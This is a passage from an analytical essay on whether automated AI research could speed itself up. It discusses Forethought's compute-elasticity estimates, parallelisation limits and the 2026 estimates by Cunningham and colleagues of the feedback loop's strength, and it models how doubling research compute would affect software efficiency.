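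Better algorithms can also reduce the compute that experiments need. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Forethought disputes the objection that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter. It points out that the largest runs grew faster than total compute over the past ten years, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near that size, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down.

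I find this reply only partly convincing. Total compute grew throughout those years, so we can't tell from them what would happen if it stopped growing. Some algorithms also help only at large scale, as the earlier comparison of Transformers with LSTMs suggests. If researchers need more compute to benefit from their next discovery, progress on a fixed fleet could stall even if they have plenty of ideas.

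Forethought concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. It gives a 10% to 40% chance that software could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware.

If the sceptics are right, extra chips are especially valuable to a developer that already has plenty of AI researchers. With ρ at −1 and almost unlimited labour, doubling the chips nearly doubles the pace of progress. But the pace then reaches a new ceiling, and only more chips can raise it again.

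Research may also be hard to divide, even with enough chips. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that a second team making the same discovery adds almost nothing, unlike a second factory making the same product, which doubles output. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones. In his model, the number of researchers who can usefully work at once depends on the tools for dividing and combining their work. If these tools improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, they don't hold progress back. If they improve more slowly, acceleration takes longer or never happens. Nobody has measured how fast they improve, so estimates of r alone cannot show whether a one-time gain would speed up later growth.

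### How strong the loop is in 2026

AI systems already do part of the research, so researchers can roughly estimate the current feedback. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, conclude that the feedback is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but seems to be strengthening.

The analysis uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks to measure AI systems and rises by about 4.5 points when effective compute doubles. It assumes that r is 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Each doubling of software then takes twice as much research as the last, so progress speeds up only if 4.5 extra points more than double research effort. That requires each point to raise research effort by about 15%.

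The actual gain seems to have been about 9% per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 1.09, per point. At that rate, 4.5 points multiply research effort by only 1.5, so each doubling of software takes about 35% longer than the one before. A fully automated loop with r at 0.7 would slow down at the same rate.

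Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation. The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from staff judging their own work, and a lower figure would make the loop weaker. But a recent rise might not show up in an average over the whole period. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers and found that Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

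Even if the loop became strong enough, the acceleration might be brief, because AI may get much better at improving one part of the training software but not another. Suppose two processes each use half of a developer's compute. If AI improves one until it needs almost no compute but cannot improve the other, total efficiency at most doubles. The ceiling on utilisation limits gains in a similar way.

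### Doubling research compute for two years

Suppose a developer doubles its research compute by reassigning all the chips that serve its customers, as OpenAI could have done in 2025. To isolate the effect on software, assume that AI systems do all the research, doubling compute doubles their output, and the total number of chips is fixed. A new model takes three months to train, and its better software can speed up the research only after that.

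Without the extra compute, software improves by a factor of 1.41 in the first three months. This matches the six-month doubling time that Eth and Davidson estimated for 2025. The table shows the software's efficiency relative to the start.

| Time | r = 0.7, unchanged | r = 0.7, doubled compute | r = 1.2, unchanged | r = 1.2, doubled compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
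| 6 months | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 6.3 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 2 years | 7.4 | 19 | 30 | 1,000 |

With r at 0.7, the extra compute raises growth in the first three months from 41% to 78%. By the last three months of the second year, growth is 27% with the extra compute and 20% without it. The developer ends up with software 2.6 times as efficient as it would otherwise have had.

With r at 1.2, the advantage keeps growing and reaches a factor of 34 after two years. This result depends heavily on the training time. If each improvement sped up research immediately, the same equations would give infinite efficiency after 22 months. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains why this cannot happen if every round of improvement takes some minimum time. Only a finite number of rounds fit into two years, and each adds a finite amount, although growth can still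 be faster than exponential.

A developer that still relied on people would get a smaller boost. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, and they use shares of spending to estimate how much each input contributes. By that method, doubling compute with the same staff multiplies research effort by 2^(2/3), or about 1.6.

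The developer would also lose the revenue that helps pay for new chips. Suppose this cut the growth of its fleet from fourfold to twofold a year. After two years, it would have a quarter as many chips as it otherwise would, which would more than cancel the 2.6-fold software gain at r = 0.7.

Better use of the existing fleet avoids this loss. Eliminating failures, slow machines and uneven work could raise research compute by a factor of up to 1.24 without taking any chips from customers. In the same model, if r is 0.7, software would then be 1.3 times as efficient after two years as it would have been without the extra compute. If r is 1.2, it would be 2.3 times as efficient.
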